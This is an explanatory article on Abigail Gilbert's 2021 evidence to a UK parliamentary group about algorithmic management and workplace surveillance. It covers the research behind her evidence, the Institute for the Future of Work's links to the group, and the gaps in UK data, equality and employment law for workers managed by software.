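# Abigail Gilbert's evidence to Parliament on AI at work and workers' rights

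## Who Abigail Gilbert is and what evidence she gave

Dr Abigail Gilbert is Co-Executive Director of the Institute for the Future of Work (IFOW), a British research organisation that studies how new technology changes jobs. On 18 May 2021 she spoke at the opening session of an inquiry into AI and surveillance in the workplace, which a cross-party group of MPs and peers had just set up. Her field is algorithmic management, the use of software to allocate, monitor, assess, pay or discipline workers, wholly or partly in place of a human manager. In November 2021 the group published its conclusions and called for an Accountability for Algorithms Act, which would require organisations to study a system's likely effects on people before using it.

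Gilbert worked as an academic and in policy before joining the leadership of the Institute for the Future of Work, according to its *About us* page. She sits on the board of the Work and Equalities Institute, a research centre at the University of Manchester. In 2020 she wrote a study of AI in hiring with Logan Graham, Joshua Simons and Anna Thomas, which proposed a way to assess a recruitment system's impact on equality. In a later work on pay, *Not Just a Matter of Oasis Tickets*, she and Marriott compared the shifting price of a concert ticket with earnings that an algorithm sets.

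Gilbert came before the parliamentary group because of a longer study, *The Amazonian Era* (2021), which she wrote with Thomas. They argued that management methods from the gig economy had spread into established firms. They interviewed frontline workers and technology developers, surveyed members of the shopworkers' union USDAW, and reviewed the market for the software involved. Gilbert was then IFOW's Principal Researcher, and Thomas, a former employment barrister and one of IFOW's founders, was its Director. The study's findings belong to both women, even where Gilbert presented them.

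### Select committees and all-party groups

A select committee is an official body of one or both Houses of Parliament. For example, the House of Commons appoints the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee to examine the spending, administration and policy of one government department and its associated public bodies, as the committee explains at the front of *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024).

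Such a committee takes written and oral evidence. People and organisations submit written evidence after a public call, usually by a deadline, and the committee publishes each document with a reference number and the sender's name. In oral evidence, witnesses answer members' questions, and the committee publishes a transcript. The July 2026 transcript from the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026) numbers each question, so a reader can trace any remark to its speaker. The members then agree a report and expect the government to reply. Members of the Commons science committee agreed all 124 paragraphs of their interim report, *The governance of artificial intelligence* (2023), at a formal meeting, and several of those paragraphs list points that ministers should answer.

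Working Families (2025), a charity that acts as secretariat to another all-party parliamentary group (APPG), describes APPGs as informal bodies that members of the two Houses run for themselves, often with administrative help from outside organisations. They can hold events, campaign and publish reports, but they have no official powers. The group that heard Gilbert invited witnesses and called what they said "evidence", but its final report carries a notice that neither House had approved it. Strictly speaking, Gilbert gave evidence to a group of parliamentarians, not to Parliament.

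### The 2021 inquiry

The APPG on the Future of Work registered on 2 November 2020, reviving a name that an earlier group had used from 2017. Conservative MP David Davis and Labour MP Clive Lewis chaired it, and its vice-chairs included Liberal Democrat and Scottish National Party members. The Institute for the Future of Work (IFOW) was the group's research partner from the outset, according to the institute's *IFOW announced as Strategic Research Partner to All Party Parliamentary Group* (2020).

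Six months later the group opened its inquiry, which ran from May to July 2021 with support from the Joseph Rowntree Charitable Trust, a grant-making foundation. The final report, the APPG on the Future of Work's *The New Frontier* (2021), says the inquiry was prompted by growing public concern about AI and surveillance at work and by the publication of *The Amazonian Era*. Davis and Lewis cited that study's main findings in the *Times* article that announced the inquiry.

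Three people spoke on 18 May, according to the Institute for the Future of Work (IFOW). Gilbert presented IFOW's research. Mary Towers, an employment rights officer at the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of British trade unions, described the TUC's project on AI. James Bloodworth, a journalist, had written a book about working undercover in low-paid jobs for six months. Thomas (2021) wrote in *IFOW Newsletter May 2021* that the session looked at AI from the point of view of the people working under it.

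A session on the law followed on 8 June, and the witnesses at another on 13 July included Tabitha Goldstaub, chair of the government's AI Council, and David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. Several of the APPG's endnotes date the evidence of three legal witnesses, Helen Mountfield QC, Emma Wright and Jeremias Adams-Prassl, to 18 May. The endnotes are probably wrong, because IFOW's account from the time lists none of them on that day's panel and announces the legal session for 8 June. A reader who relied on the endnotes alone might think Gilbert took part in a debate about legislation that took place three weeks later.

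### What Gilbert told the group

No transcript or recording of the 18 May session has been found. The only known record of her evidence is one quotation in the final report and five endnotes in which the APPG on the Future of Work cites her evidence as the source of particular points.

In the quotation, Gilbert described what she had found among people whose shifts and work rates were controlled by software. Women were cancelling care responsibilities to answer last-minute changes to their shifts. Workers had stopped talking to one another to keep up the pace. Disabled workers were leaving, or losing their jobs, because they could not meet the systems' standards. She said the effects reached beyond any one workforce: "It is impacting communities and changing what 'work' is." The APPG cut part of the middle of the passage, marking the cut with an ellipsis, and printed it beside its proposals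 on flexible working and reasonable notice of shifts. She gives no figures in it, so it is unclear how many people each harm affected.

The endnotes are less direct evidence of what Gilbert said, because the wording is the group's. Two of them credit her alone. One supports the statement that AI's adverse effects were felt across the whole economy, but most by key workers in essential services. The other supports the statement that employers who introduced some of these systems without regard to workers' needs might be undermining productivity instead of raising it. The APPG notes in both that she was drawing on *The Amazonian Era*.

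The remaining three endnotes credit her jointly with other witnesses, so it is impossible to tell how much of each point came from her. One cites her with Towers and Adams-Prassl for the finding that employers' use of monitoring and management software had grown significantly during the pandemic. Another cites her with Towers and Andrew Pakes, then research director of the trade union Prospect, for the broader claim that AI was changing the nature of work, who does it and how. The third cites her and Towers for the APPG's finding that people had very little confidence that anyone could hold the designers and users of these systems to account.

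The report's recommendations are the APPG's. Neither the quotation nor the endnotes show Gilbert arguing for any particular clause of the proposed Act on 18 May, though she had already backed such a law in *The Amazonian Era*.

### Written submissions, and the evidence of Anna Thomas

Gilbert's name is hard to find in the formal record of select committees. IFOW made a written submission, number GAI0063, to the science committee's inquiry into AI governance. The submission is listed at the back of the committee's report, *The governance of artificial intelligence*, and dates from no later than 19 July 2023, when the committee agreed the report. The entry gives only the institute's name, while others in the list name individuals, such as David Leslie, so it is best read as the institute's evidence rather than any one person's. Nobody from IFOW gave oral evidence in the sessions the report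 lists.

The Business and Trade Committee held three public hearings for its inquiry into AI and the workforce, in April, June and July 2026, and Gilbert did not appear as a witness at any of them. It is unclear whether she or IFOW submitted written evidence before the deadline of 3 April.

When IFOW has spoken to select committees, the speaker has been Anna Thomas. Her oral evidence includes these appearances:

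- **November 2020, Work and Pensions Committee.** Thomas appeared with Alan Felstead, a professor at Cardiff University, in the transcript that the House of Commons (2020) published. The inquiry concerned the Department for Work and Pensions' preparations for changes in the world of work.
- **15 November 2022, Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy Committee.** She was one of four witnesses on a panel in the Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy Committee's *Post-pandemic economic growth* (2022) inquiry, alongside representatives of the GMB union, a staffing trade body and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of data and AI.
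- **5 July 2023, Joint Committee on Human Rights.** The Joint Committee on Human Rights, which draws its members from both Houses, questioned her with Adams-Prassl and Sian McKinley. The session dealt with AI and surveillance at work in the light of the rights to private life and to freedom from discrimination.
- **8 July 2026, Business and Trade Committee.** Thomas spoke about the support that workers need as tasks and roles change, on a panel that also included the economist Carl-Benedikt Frey.

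Thomas also spoke at a meeting on precarious work on 17 October 2022, but that was for another informal group, the APPG on AI, according to its brief (APPG AI, 2023). The Institute for the Future of Work announced that it would give evidence on 10 May, apparently in 2023, to a Public Bill Committee, which examines a proposed law in detail. It did not say who would speak.

Committees tend to blur the distinction between a witness and their institute. The business committee's April 2023 report summarised Thomas's evidence as a warning from the Institute for the Future of Work (IFOW), according to the institute's *BEIS Committee Report* case study. A later reader might wrongly attribute Thomas's evidence to Gilbert, who now helps to run IFOW.

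### IFOW as witness and as secretariat

IFOW supplied a witness to the 2021 inquiry and was also the APPG's secretariat, which handles a group's administration. Parallel Parliament's *Future of Work APPG* page, a copy of the group's entry in the official register, lists this service as a benefit in kind from November 2020 to November 2021 and records no direct financial benefits. The entry dates from January 2021, four months before Gilbert testified, and lists her as the group's contact for public enquiries. People answering the inquiry's call for evidence had to write to an IFOW address.

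The APPG commissioned the final report, which was also "researched and written with support from" IFOW, according to its closing page. The Institute for the Future of Work's *MPs call on the government to urgently regulate use of AI* (2021) pointed out that the report cites two of the institute's own studies, *The Amazonian Era* and *Mind the Gap* (2020). IFOW's Equality Task Force had first proposed the Accountability for Algorithms Act in *Mind the Gap*. Mountfield, who chaired that task force, and Anne-Marie Imafidon, an IFOW trustee, were also witnesses to the inquiry. With Gilbert, three of the ten witnesses had a formal tie to the institute. Two more, Adams-Prassl and Leslie, are senior research fellows there today, though they may not have been in 2021.

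The APPG's agreement adds little independent support for the law IFOW proposed. IFOW's study prompted the inquiry, its staff ran the office and helped to write the conclusions, and the main recommendation was one that IFOW had already published.

The group's backing still has some value. Davis, Lewis and the Labour peer Jim Knight signed the introduction, which gave new duties on employers cross-party support from one Conservative and two Labour parliamentarians. Several witnesses also had no evident link to IFOW. One of them, Goldstaub, who chaired the government's advisory council, told the inquiry that companies should deal with adverse effects early in a product's development rather than after the event. Her evidence supports the general approach but does not endorse the Act.

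A second IFOW proposal was for a "Work 5.0 Strategy", a plan across government departments for long-term changes in work. The Work and Pensions Committee took up the idea in June 2021, according to the Institute for the Future of Work's *Work and Pensions Committee adopts the Institute's 'Work 5.0' recommendation* (2021). Five months later the APPG, with IFOW as its secretariat, declared strong support for the committee's recommendation. The APPG's support added little to the evidence of outside agreement. The select committee's decision is better evidence because its members had also heard from unions, academics and a professional body for personnel managers.

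The register entry was public, and the final report's cover names IFOW as "strategic research partner". IFOW still provides the secretariat, according to its *APPG on the Future of Work* page, and the group's current co-chairs are Knight and Andrew Pakes, the former Prospect witness, who is now an MP. When Thomas appeared before the Business and Trade Committee on 8 July 2026, Justin Madders, a Labour member, stated for the record, before his first question to the panel, that IFOW clerks the APPG.

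## What algorithmic management does to work

### What counts as algorithmic management

Gilbert's evidence concerns algorithmic management, in which software does some or all of a manager's job. The OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) similarly defines it as software that fully or partially automates tasks human managers used to do. In *The Algorithmic Management of work and its implications in different contexts*, Baiocco, Fernández-Macías and colleagues (2022) define it as computer-programmed procedures for coordinating an organisation's labour. Neither definition requires AI, so a simple formula that assigns shifts could qualify.

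Surveillance means collecting data about workers, whether or not anyone acts on it, as when a swipe-card system only stores arrival times. The system becomes part of algorithmic management when software uses those times to issue a warning or cut next week's hours. Automation usually means replacing the worker, as when a robot picks goods from a warehouse shelf, whereas algorithmic management keeps the picker and automates part of the supervisor's job.

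A harder case is a supermarket whose software forecasts customer numbers and proposes a rota each week, which the manager always approves unchanged. Although the manager formally decides, the software in practice allocates the hours, so this is algorithmic management. The OECD lists the allocation of work schedules first among 15 uses of algorithmic management. The APPG on the Future of Work chose the term "algorithmic systems" to include partly automated decisions like this one. The software would still be doing part of the job if the manager rewrote half the rotas, but it would be surveillance if it only recorded who had worked when.

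Most current algorithmic management systems assist managers rather than deciding alone, according to the European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2025), but they often make work more intense despite the human oversight.

Estimates of how common algorithmic management is depend heavily on the definition, and none of those cited here is for Britain. The OECD included tools that only collect data in its survey of over 6,000 managers in six countries. In the United States, 90% said their firm had at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers, and the average for France, Germany, Italy and Spain was 79%. Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe*, surveyed workers rather than managers and counted only software that goes "beyond mere monitoring". They found that software automatically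 allocated the working time of 24% of EU workers, while 37% had their hours digitally monitored. EPRS cites one 2024 survey that put the share of EU workers affected at 42.3%, and another in which only 14.5% of firms used such systems.

### From measurement to pay and discipline

In warehouse order picking, for example, the employer breaks the job into units that a device can count, such as one item scanned. A handheld scanner records each item, the time and the worker. Software compares the worker's rate with a target, perhaps the site's average, and produces a score that affects the worker's shifts, bonus or disciplinary record.

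The score excludes any work the scanner cannot count. Suppose the target is 100 items an hour and a picker who normally meets it spends five minutes showing a new colleague where things are. She scans about 92 items, and the system registers a shortfall. A supervisor who saw her help might value it, but the software does not record it. The same happens when she checks fruit for bruises or takes extra care with a heavy load. If the target follows the site's average, each worker who stops doing these unmeasured tasks raises the average, and anyone who still does them falls further behind.

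This would explain some of what Gilbert told the APPG, such as that workers had stopped talking to one another to keep up the pace. It would also explain why disabled workers were leaving, because a uniform target makes no allowance for a disability unless somebody adjusts it. A fabric technician described similar pressure in a focus group for *The Pissarides Review into the Future of Work and Wellbeing* (2025): "You just get quicker and quicker, more and more workload". The review was a three-year research programme by the Institute for the Future of Work, and its team included Gilbert and Thomas.

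Outside the United States, employers use software to evaluate workers much less than to instruct or monitor them. In the four European countries that the OECD surveyed, 69% of managers said their firms had tools to instruct workers and 67% had tools to monitor them, but only 35% had tools to evaluate them. Across all six countries, 14% of managers reported tools that sanction poor performance and 23% reported tools that reward good performance. Many firms therefore use software to measure work but not to determine the consequences, although managers may still act on the measurements.

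### *The Amazonian Era*

Gilbert took her account of these effects from *The Amazonian Era*, which IFOW published on 13 May 2021, five days before she spoke. Trust for London and the Open Society Foundation paid for the report's interviews, survey of USDAW members and software review. The report focused mainly on essential services. Gilbert and Thomas argued that employers in these services could now buy the gig economy's methods as ready-made products.

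The findings relate to several principles in the Good Work Charter, IFOW's list of what makes work decent. On autonomy, Gilbert and Thomas found that algorithmic systems were intensifying work and reducing the value of workers' skill and judgement. On dignity, 55.7% of the workers surveyed felt less valued by their employer after changes made in the previous five years. About 49% felt less fulfilled by their work, and 38% felt less valued by society because of changes to their job. On participation, workers either did not know how to question a system or obtain redress, or found that the procedures for doing so did not exist or did not work.

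Gilbert and Thomas also described how irregular shifts and competition between colleagues damaged relationships among staff and weakened work as a source of community. Developers reported that employers were experimenting with data obtained by invasive means "just because they can". Their evidence is perhaps the most revealing, since they had a commercial interest in the products.

This kind of study is good at showing how a harm comes about. A worker can explain why she cancelled childcare when her rota changed, and a developer can explain what the software lets an employer see. The study is much weaker evidence of how common the harms are. Members of one union are not a random sample of British workers, and people with a grievance may be more willing to answer. The survey figures also cover changes over five years ending in the first year of the pandemic, which altered shop work in many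 ways unrelated to software. Without a comparison group of similar workers not managed by algorithms, nobody can say how much of the 55.7% is due to algorithmic management.

### Pay set by an algorithm

Gilbert later extended the argument to wages with Jo Marriott, IFOW's head of partnerships. They compared wages with concert ticket prices, starting with the anger of Oasis fans who found that prices rose with demand and with other factors the sellers did not reveal. Their example for earnings was Uber, whose "surge" pricing raises fares when riders outnumber drivers to bring more drivers online.

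Gilbert and her co-authors argued that algorithmic management makes workers' pay unstable and opaque. They wrote that gig workers' earnings often average below the minimum wage, that workers cannot see how the system sets prices or contest the outcome, and that such systems often rely on personal profiling and have reproduced racial and spatial inequalities. They gave no figures for any of this, so these points are best treated as their claims.

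The comparison with concert tickets fits some of these complaints better than others. A fan loses when demand pushes the price up, whereas a driver may gain from a surge and lose when demand falls. Their shared problem is that someone else sets the price by a hidden rule. The driver has more at stake, because it is easier to go without a concert than without rent money. Profiling would make matters worse, since two drivers could then receive different offers for the same trip without knowing it.

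Gilbert and Marriott also explained why they think the law has been slow to address these practices. Drawing on Lina Khan, who chaired the US Federal Trade Commission from 2021 to 2025, they blamed the Chicago School of economists for narrowing competition policy to consumer prices. A platform that keeps fares low can pass that test even if it uses its market power against the people who do the work. They contrasted this approach with the principle that "labour is not a commodity", from the International Labour Organization's Declaration of Philadelphia.

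Their prediction for other workers is more speculative. They acknowledged that dynamic pay seems confined to the gig economy for now, but argued that algorithmic management makes it easier to introduce elsewhere. Once software can predict how much labour a firm needs each hour and match people to tasks, the firm can replace employees with self-employed workers and vary their pay. They called this "gigification", and reported a warning from the Independent Workers' Union of Great Britain that the gig model was spreading into care, logistics and cleaning.

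In support, they cited the OECD for the claim that 90% of American workplaces use digital monitoring. The OECD's figure actually counts firms with any tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate staff, so it shows that such tools are widespread but doesn't measure dynamic pay. There is better evidence that the gig economy still differs from ordinary employment. *Algorithmic control*, by Eurofound, the EU agency that studies working conditions, describes a survey in which three-quarters of online platform workers reported constant time tracking and half reported surveillance of their screens.

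### Later evidence on wellbeing

The Institute for the Future of Work (IFOW) has since produced a much larger survey of British workers. IFOW's *Does technology use impact UK workers' quality of life?* (2024) gives the sample as nearly 5,000 people, the final report of the Pissarides Review gives over 5,000, and Canadian HR Reporter's *Why some tech has negative outcomes for employee wellbeing* gives over 6,000. IFOW says the results informed an APPG session on 13 March 2024, so the group that had heard Gilbert also heard this later evidence.

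The researchers measured quality of life with the EQ-5D-3L, a standard health questionnaire covering mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. The answers convert into a single score, where 1 is full health, 0 is equivalent to death, and a few health states score slightly below 0. People who often used laptops, smartphones and messaging tools tended to have higher scores, while those who often used AI software, robots or wearable devices tended to have lower ones, especially women aged 35 to 49.

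The survey also asked how technology had changed 18 aspects of people's jobs, and the answers were mixed. Some 43.6% reported more surveillance of themselves or colleagues, and 41.3% reported more opportunity to communicate with colleagues. Over half said they had more chances to learn. Frequent users of AI reported more say in decisions, better career prospects and more consistent schedules, but also a greater fear of losing their jobs. In a related paper, Soffia, Leiva-Granados and colleagues (2024) found little support for the claim that AI and automation would relieve people of routine work.

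Wearables, which can track a worker's movements, are the closest of these categories to what Gilbert described. Their users reported heavier workloads, more repetitive tasks, more antisocial hours and a feeling of constant monitoring. No other technology was associated with as many negative changes. However, they also reported rising pay, fairer performance evaluations and more predictable hours. The finding on predictable hours is hard to reconcile with *The Amazonian Era*, which had associated algorithmic systems with irregular shifts.

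The survey tests algorithmic management only indirectly because it sorted technology by type of device. A shop assistant whose shifts arrive through a phone app would count as a smartphone user, and that group did well. The survey also covered only one point in time, and people in worse health may be more likely to hold jobs that involve wearables. The Institute for the Future of Work acknowledged that it lacked the longitudinal data to tell whether the ill effects would fade as workers got used to the technology.

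A European survey comes closer to the question. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues, at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, had interviewers telephone 70,316 people in all 27 EU countries in late 2024 and early 2025. They then grouped workers by the combination of monitoring and algorithmic management that each one faced:

| Group | What the workers faced | Share of EU workers | Working conditions |
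|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Every form of monitoring and algorithmic management | About 2% | More stress, less autonomy and flexibility |
| Physical | Tracking of location, with software directing the work | About 7% | More stress, less autonomy and flexibility |
| Informational | Tracking of computer activity and similar tasks, with software evaluating performance | About 9% | No significant harm |

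The physical group works mostly in mining, transport and logistics, and the informational group is most common in finance and insurance. This supports Gilbert's account of warehouse and delivery work. It gives less support to the APPG's broader statement, citing her, that people felt AI's adverse effects across the whole economy. The result is a correlation, and logistics jobs may be more stressful for other reasons.

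In the OECD survey, 60% of managers who use these tools said that algorithmic management had improved their decisions, mainly because they had more information, decided faster and had more freedom to decide. Better decisions could help workers too, if they made treatment more consistent. But these managers were judging their own performance, and nearly two-thirds of all those using the tools had concerns. The most common, reported by 28%, was that nobody was clearly accountable when a decision was wrong. American managers commonly thought the tools reduced bias, while those in Europe and Japan were more likely to see no change or an increase.

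### The software and the employer's choices

The Pissarides Review concluded that nothing inherent in a technology determines whether it is good or bad for workers. In one of its focus groups, a sales representative whose employer had put a tracker in his van said, "I felt like I was being watched." He found that he had to account closely for his time, a requirement set by his employer rather than by the tracker, which only supplied his location.

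Two results from the Review support this view. Quality of life was higher among people who felt they had rights at work and whose employers' personnel policies emphasised wellbeing. The Review's research on firms also found better outcomes for jobs and skills where employers involved staff in designing and introducing new technology. Neither result fully separates the effects of the tool from those of the employer, because considerate employers may also buy less intrusive tools. A better test would compare the effects of the same software under different managers.

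The Review's conclusion probably goes too far, because software also changes what an employer can choose to do. Few supervisors could have timed every item that every picker handled, but a cheap scanner now does it all day. Developers told Gilbert and Thomas that employers collected data because they could, and the technology had made that choice easy.

Comparisons between countries suggest that rules and institutions outside the firm also matter. *Job quality and the platformisation of regular work* (2026), which uses the same European survey, found that some combinations of monitoring and algorithmic management were associated with less autonomy and more intense work. Almost all of these associations came from Central and Eastern European countries, while the results for Western Europe were generally neutral. The paper attributes the contrast to labour market institutions. Other differences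 between the regions could contribute, but the software alone cannot easily explain the contrast. The survey did not cover Britain, so it cannot show which region's pattern is closer to the experience of British workers.

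## Where employment, equality and data protection law fall short

A British employer that manages staff with software must comply with data protection law, the Equality Act 2010 and employment law. The Institute for the Future of Work (IFOW) and the APPG argued that these laws do not protect workers adequately. IFOW's *Mind the Gap* (2020), the final report of Helen Mountfield's Equality Task Force, makes the case most fully. The legal argument is therefore theirs and Mountfield's rather than Gilbert's.

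### The argument

Neither IFOW nor the APPG numbered the premises, but their reasoning runs roughly like this:

1. Algorithmic systems make or shape important decisions about workers, such as who gets a shift, a bonus or a warning.
2. Each branch of law deals with only part of the harm that these decisions can cause.
3. Most remedies come after the harm and depend on one person bringing a claim.
4. A worker who cannot see how a system works cannot bring that claim.
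5. Many harms therefore fall between the three branches.

The APPG on the Future of Work accepted Mountfield's evidence that existing regulation was inadequate. It added that the law tended to obscure these problems rather than catch them.

The argument depends mostly on the premise about visibility. Emma Wright, director of the Institute of AI, asked the inquiry how anyone could correct a decision without understanding the data behind it. The APPG also cited IFOW's survey of USDAW members, in which 67% of 974 respondents were "not at all confident" that they knew how their data was used to assess or predict their performance. That is good evidence that many of these workers didn't know how their data was used, but it doesn't show how many had a valid claim.

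The conclusion that existing law falls short is ambiguous. A harm can go without a remedy because no rule forbids it, or because a rule forbids it but nobody manages to use that rule. Only a new law can fix the first problem, while better enforcement might fix the second. *An Accountability for Algorithms Act* (2020), the Institute for the Future of Work's summary of *Mind the Gap*, raises both. It describes a "regulatory lacuna" in which nobody is sufficiently accountable for key choices in a system's design and use. It also says that the Equality Act "has much to offer", and that existing regulators lack the means to hold big data companies to account.

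According to the Institute for the Future of Work's *Announcing the IFOW Equality Task Force*, the task force tested the law against hypothetical cases based on research, and its members included a representative of the equality regulator, the Equality and Human Rights Commission. Hypothetical cases can reveal a missing rule as well as real ones can, but they can't show how often the rule would be needed.

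In another such case, an invented worker named Leah has been a picker in a private company's warehouse for three years and has rheumatoid arthritis. Software sets every picker a target of 100 items an hour, based on the site's average. On bad days Leah scans 80. After three weeks below the target, the software drafts a written warning, and her supervisor signs it without speaking to her.

### Data protection law

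Leah might start by asking for a copy of her data. Article 15 of the UK General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR), the version of an EU law that Britain kept after Brexit, gives her the right to one. If her employer uses automated decision-making, she can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". In *Algorithmic Management and a New Generation of Rights at Work*, Atkinson and Collins (2024) reported that workers had had mixed success with such requests. They are employment lawyers who wrote for a labour-movement think tank and want new rights, but they describe in detail the rules as they stood in January 2024.

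Even a full reply would cover only Leah. Her scan records would show that she missed the target, which she already knows, but not whether other pickers with health conditions also receive more warnings. Such a pattern would be the best sign of a fault in the system.

In 2021 Article 22 of the UK GDPR also generally prohibited decisions "based solely" on automated processing if they had legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Leah's employer would say that the supervisor made the decision. She could correctly answer that, in law, a signature given without thought is not meaningful human involvement. But to prove that the supervisor signed without thinking, she would need to know what the supervisor did beforehand, and her own data is unlikely to include that. Atkinson and Collins also doubted that Article 22 covered uses of software such as allocating shifts or calculating pay,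 because the effects might not be significant enough.

Employers must carry out a data protection impact assessment before they process data in ways that pose a high risk to people's rights, as much monitoring of staff does. According to Atkinson and Collins, the law did not require employers to consult workers about the assessment or to publish it. Leah's employer may therefore have written one that she will never see.

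These assessments weaken the APPG's claim that companies did not have to produce "any assessment" of how their systems affected their workforce. The group evidently knew about them, since an endnote in its report encourages employers to disclose theirs voluntarily. The claim is fair only if "any assessment" means an assessment of the effects on work as a whole, including its pace and the skill it requires.

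Leah could complain to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection. The ICO can investigate her employer but cannot award her compensation, so she would have to sue to get it.

### The Equality Act

The Equality Act bans discrimination related to listed characteristics, including sex, race and disability. Leah's arthritis would probably count as a disability, which the Act defines as an impairment with a substantial and long-term effect on someone's ability to carry out normal day-to-day activities. She could then rely on several parts of the Act:

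- **Reasonable adjustments.** If the employer knows of her condition, or should know, it must take reasonable steps to remove the disadvantage, perhaps by lowering her target.
- **Discrimination arising from disability.** The employer may not treat her badly because of something her disability causes, such as a slower scan rate, unless it can justify doing so.
- **Indirect discrimination.** A uniform target is unlawful if it puts disabled people, including Leah, at a particular disadvantage and the employer cannot justify it.

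Leah does not need to inspect the software to make any of these claims, because she knows the target, her own rate and the reason for the difference. On these facts, the premise about visibility is too strong, since a worker can sometimes challenge a result without understanding the system that produced it.

Mountfield told the APPG that the Act did not generally oblige employers or software designers "to think about or avoid discrimination and disadvantage as a proactive duty". Public bodies are an exception, because the public sector equality duty requires them to consider equality in advance. The duty to make adjustments is also partly preventive, but an employer owes it only to a particular worker whose disability it knows about or ought to know about. Before switching the software on, Leah's employer did not have to check under the Act whether a uniform target would disadvantage disabled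 pickers, and could wait until somebody fell behind.

Secrecy would matter much more if the software gave each picker a hidden score and used it to share out the best shifts. A picker who suspected that the scores favoured men would have to produce some evidence of discrimination before the employer had to explain itself, and Atkinson and Collins pointed out that the evidence is usually inside the system.

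*Algorithms, apps & artificial intelligence 2*, by the barristers' chambers Cloisters, suggests a partial way round this. It concludes that data protection law does not effectively force organisations to open up their algorithms, but that claimants might use the secrecy to their advantage. It relies on *Danfoss*, a 1989 European case about an opaque pay system. The court held that once women showed they earned less on average, the employer had to prove the system did not discriminate. The picker would still need figures comparing men and women, which one worker can rarely collect.

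The Act also does not protect people whose disadvantage is unrelated to a listed characteristic. Atkinson and Collins gave the examples of social class and new groups that software creates by combining data about people's lives and online behaviour.

### Employment law

Leah has little basis for an unfair dismissal claim at an employment tribunal, because she has received a written warning but still has her job. She could resign and argue that her employer had in effect dismissed her, but she would have to prove a very serious breach of her contract.

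Leah's legal position improves if her employer dismisses her, because it would then need a fair reason, such as her capability, and a fair procedure. Guidance from Acas, the public body that helps resolve workplace disputes, expects an employer to investigate, explain the problem, listen to the employee and allow an appeal. Atkinson and Collins concluded that these steps appear to make a fully automated dismissal unlawful. The tribunal would ask whether dismissing Leah was within the range of responses open to a reasonable employer, but it would not set a better target.

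Only employees can claim unfair dismissal. An agency worker without employee status cannot, even if he picks orders alongside an employee under the same software and target. In 2021 most employees also needed two years' service before they could claim.

Leah's colleagues might have objected to the target before the software arrived, but existing consultation duties would have given them few openings:

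| Existing route | What it covers | Why it might miss the target |
|---|---|---|
| Health and safety law | Risks from new technology and changes in working practices | Concerns health and safety only, and employers need not act on workers' objections |
| Information and consultation rules | Wider changes at work, if 2% of the workforce asks for an agreement | Few workers may know to ask |
| Compulsory bargaining with a recognised union | Pay, hours and holidays | A work rate is none of these |

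The UK government's *Make Work Pay* (2026), a consultation paper on workplace monitoring, describes the first two of these routes as "procedural and situational" and says they do not generally cover the routine adoption of technology. The APPG had reached a similar view, citing polling for the TUC in which only 31% of workers agreed that their workplace consulted staff before introducing new technology.

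### Would better enforcement be enough?

Leah's case gives some support to people who think Britain needs better enforcement more than new law. The Equality Act covers her warning, and unfair dismissal law would cover her dismissal. In an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Biometrics equality*, the government said the Act already prohibits discrimination through the use of an algorithm. In its 2026 paper, the UK government called the existing rules "a strong foundation" but accepted that employers did not always understand them or apply them consistently. New legislation could make this worse. In *Monitoring Technologies in UK Workplaces*, Gillham, Pati and Alam (2026) asked whether the government's proposals would bring clarity or simply add complexity for businesses.

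Between March 2025 and January 2026 the ICO spoke to about 30 employers that used automated tools in recruitment. Keystone Law (2026) quotes the ICO's main finding, that many were "likely relying on solely automated decisions". The law already restricted such decisions. Employers did not consistently let candidates challenge the results, and many did not explain the process to them, according to Mondaq's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations*. The sample was small and covered only hiring, but the findings suggest that some employers break the rules without realising that the rules apply to them.

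Enforcement has also been weak. Atkinson and Collins found that most complaints to the ICO led to no further action, and that the regulator had not prioritised data processing at work. Witnesses told the APPG that regulators lacked powers and resources.

The Institute for the Future of Work (IFOW) argues that guidance and enforcement are not enough. In November 2020 the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, then a government advisory body, recommended further guidance in its review of bias in algorithms. An adviser to the review from IFOW supported the findings on the institute's blog but argued that the review should have called for new legislation.

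IFOW has the better argument on prevention. The equality regulator could not use the Equality Act to penalise Leah's employer merely for failing to test the target in advance, however well funded it was. A better-funded tribunal still could not hear an unfair dismissal claim from the agency worker in the next aisle. The objection is stronger in Leah's case, because her main obstacles to getting a remedy are a lack of knowledge, time and money. The APPG's description of harms that fall between the branches of law fits the agency worker much better than it fits her.

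### What the two Acts of 2025 changed

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened the rules on automated decisions. Section 80 of the Act replaced Article 22 on 5 February 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI and Automated Decision-Making in the UK (Part I)*. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from a general ban with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system with safeguards. An employer that uses software alone to make a significant decision about a worker must now give her information about it and let her respond, ask for a human to intervene and contest the outcome.

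Stricter limits still apply to decisions involving "special category" data, which includes health information (Lewis Silkin, *UK data reform becomes reality*, 2026). These limits would probably not help Leah, because the software used only her scan rate and had no record of her arthritis. They might well have applied if her employer had entered her diagnosis so that the software could lower her target. The new law may therefore treat a system that ignores her condition more leniently than one that allows for it.

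It is also unclear how much workplace software the new rules cover. The ICO's draft guidance of 31 March 2026, *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, limits them to significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement. They do not cover systems that only apply rules a human has already set, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*. If a manager chose the figure of 100 and the software only flagged anyone below it, Leah's employer could argue that the safeguards did not apply. A target that the software keeps recalculating from the site's average is harder to classify. However, the UK government lists disciplinary action, performance assessment and shift allocation among the decisions that could be significant, which is broader than Atkinson and Collins had expected under Article 22.

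The loss of the old ban may matter less in practice than the change in the law suggests, because many employers in the ICO's recruitment study seem to have overlooked it. A safeguard that employers apply could help Leah more than a ban they ignore, but she would have to use it herself after receiving the warning.

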